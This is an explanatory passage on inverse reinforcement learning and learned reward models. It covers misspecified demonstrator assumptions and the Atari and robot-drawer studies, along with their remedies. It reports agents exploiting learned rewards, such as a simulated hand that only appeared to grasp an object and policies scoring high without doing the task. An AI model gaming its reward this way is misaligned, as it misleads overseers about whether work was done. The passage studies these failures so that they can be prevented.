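The theorem therefore implies only that poor demonstrations do not change which policies are optimal under the environment reward, and it does not limit how much they can slow learning.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

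When an inferred reward is the only reward, the result depends on what the IRL method assumes about the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. In their analysis, the algorithm sees the demonstrator's complete policy and returns a reward that would explain it if the assumption were true. A wrong assumption is harmless if every reward the algorithm could return is equivalent to the true one. Their stricter standard of equivalence requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and their weaker one requires only the same optimal policies.

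| Assumed demonstrator | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any demonstrator who tries every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong entropy weight | Only a formal condition, with no simple description |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ∗), where β sets how consistently it picks the best action. If the true β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice too large, but this does not change how it ranks policies.

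The weaker standard allows much larger errors. A driver who takes the best of three routes on 40% of days and each of the others on 30% meets it, whatever the reason for the variation. But if a driver usually takes a slower road out of habit, the standard is not met, and the algorithm will infer that the slower road is better.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no method based on these models can guarantee a distance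 below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error would at least lead to similar policies, but this result shows that it may not.

Skalse and Abate explain the problem with three states. A traveller can go from the start directly to the goal, or go there by way of a stop. Suppose the traveller discounts with γ = 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. Both rewards below explain the traveller's behaviour equally well:

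| | Start to goal | Start to stop | Stop to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible inferred reward | 1 | 198 | −200 |

With γ = 0.99, the detour is worth 198 − 0.99 × 200 = 0 under the inferred reward, the same as under the true one. But with γ = 0.98, it is worth 198 − 0.98 × 200 = 2 under the inferred reward, more than the direct trip. An agent trained with the discount factor that the algorithm assumed would copy the traveller, but one trained with the traveller's actual discount factor would take the detour, even though it has no true value.

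The two extra numbers are a potential-based term with a potential of 200 at the stop, computed with the wrong γ. Because the potential can be any size, a smaller error in γ can do the same damage if the potential is larger.

This is a worst-case result. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would not return 198 and −200. Knowledge about the task can also help. Skalse and Abate noted in 2022 that if only one transition can have a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. That restriction rules out the false solution in the example. But designers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely. A designer who changes γ after the inference, perhaps to speed up learning, should therefore check the resulting behaviour again.

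A wrong transition model can cause problems even if γ stays the same, because two rewards can have the same average under one set of transition probabilities and very different averages under another, as in the earlier simulator example. Methods that learn from sampled trajectories, such as relative-entropy IRL, need not assume transition probabilities, but the agent's may still differ from the demonstrator's.

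### Agents that exploit a learned reward

A learned reward is usually most accurate on data like its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behavior scores highest, including in states that appear in no demonstration, so it tends to find errors that inflate the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example in which a person watched a simulated robot hand from one camera angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

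*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured such exploitation in nine video games. The agents first imitated human players. A network then learned a reward from comparisons between short clips of play, and the agents trained on this reward without seeing the game score. In most runs, a program used the score to make the comparisons, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the score.

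The reward network normally kept learning from new clips of the agent's play. To test a frozen reward, the researchers took the network from a successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the network was already fully trained, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose network kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed.

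Weak demonstrations also affected the learned reward. In Breakout, the human players did not tunnel behind the wall, which is an effective strategy. When a program labelled their clips as better than the agent's early play, the agent ended up with a lower score. Human annotators caused a different problem by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

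### Success and failure rising together

In the Atari games, a falling score revealed the exploitation. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where success rose along with the exploitation. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, but its starting policy sometimes opened the upper one. The researchers trained this policy with rewards from frozen video reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward 8B (Lee and colleagues), and used the simulator to record which drawer had moved. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

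| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 attempts, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the completion signal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

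Robometer has trouble telling successes from failures that involve the wrong drawer, but a designer who looked only at the success rate or the overall accuracy on recordings would miss this. If one success and one failure are drawn at random from the recordings, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. This falls to 54%, little better than chance, if the failure involves the wrong drawer. The overall accuracy is high because most failures make little progress and score low, which makes them easy to tell from successes.

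Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula like the one in relative-entropy IRL. If training maximises the reward r with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy produces each trajectory τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts. Wrong-drawer failures would also rise, from 14% to 23%, even though they score slightly lower than successes, because they score much higher than the other failures.

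Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. Before training, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements Robometer would make worse. In that arrangement, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the other two they disappeared. Pushing less strongly toward high rewards only slows the effect, and pushing more strongly can eventually replace successes with failures, as in the Atari games. In a separate test where training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviours, the success rate fell in both runs.

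General-purpose models have similar weaknesses. *SOLE-R1* describes policies trained on progress estimates from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro that achieved high predicted success without doing the task. Lee and colleagues report that a Gemini robotics model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, much like the cup hovering above the shelf.

### Retraining on the agent's own behaviour

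The most direct remedy is to label the agent's new behaviour and keep updating the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the learned reward only when they stopped these updates. With updates, the score sometimes dropped for a while, especially when labels were noisy, and then recovered. The labelling is laborious, and their full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per run.

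AIRL retrains its discriminator without human labels, but the finished reward can still mislead a new agent, as happened in the Atari games and in Gleave and colleagues' maze test.

### Adding failed attempts

Failures can show a reward model what not to reward. Shiarlis and colleagues extended maximum causal entropy IRL to learn from both successes and failures. Their method gives each feature two weights, and the reward uses the sum. The weight from successes changes until the agent's feature counts match the demonstrator's. The weight from failures is

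w = (agent's count − count in failures) / λ

One inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. If a robot passes close to people 3 times per run on average and the failed runs did so 8 times, the method gives getting close a reward weight of (3 − 8)/λ = −5/λ, which penalises it. λ starts large, so the failures hardly matter at first, and then shrinks, which increases their effect. A failed run may have been mostly right, so the method gives little influence to features on which failures and successes agree. In robot navigation tests, it generalised better than IRL from successes alone, especially when successful demonstrations were scarce.

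Researchers who train video models often have to create their own examples of failure. *SOLE-R1* inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards. Using rewards from the resulting model, policies that started out random learned 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 using rival reward models. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added failures.

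The added failures also have to resemble the mistakes the agent will exploit. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but it increased wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' test. They recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a way to avoid collecting failures. A model trained only on successes predicts how the scene should change next, and the reward depends on whether the actual change has the same direction and size. This penalises standing still or overshooting even if the scene still looks close to completion. According to the abstract, the frozen model reduced reward exploitation in several experiments, including some on real robots. The method may not catch a robot that moves the wrong drawer, because the movement is much the same.

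### Penalising uncertainty

Another option is to give less reward where the model's confidence is low. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's progress with a reference and uses the confidence of the match to control the reward. Rank2Reward has a related safeguard, a classifier that lowers the reward for states unlike the demonstrated ones, but it can also penalise a better solution than the demonstrator's.

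A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the reward model is uncertain when it is wrong. Robometer scored attempts at the wrong drawer almost as high as successful ones. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer than to those that opened the upper one. Several models trained on similar data could make the same mistake, and a penalty for disagreement between them would then have no effect.

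### Checking and repairing the reward before training

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that needs no training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels each outcome and compares the average reward for a suspected failure with the average for the outcomes it could replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the designer has to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure.

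They also found a fix for robots trained in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original position, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. Giving no reward whenever another object moved did not work for the drawers, because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring ones.

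### Keeping a true reward for success

A sparse reward that reliably measures success removes the main incentive to exploit the learned function, which can then serve as a potential. Xu and colleagues' robot results with FLORA show that combining the sparse reward with the learned function can also be fast. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the simulator's completion signal improved success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures, but real robots often have no such signal.

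Replacing that signal with another learned model brings the problem back. Robometer's published training recipe adds a penalty for each step and ends the episode when the model detects success. In the drawer task, the model classified 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes. Training with the recipe raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points, about as much as training on Robometer's score alone.
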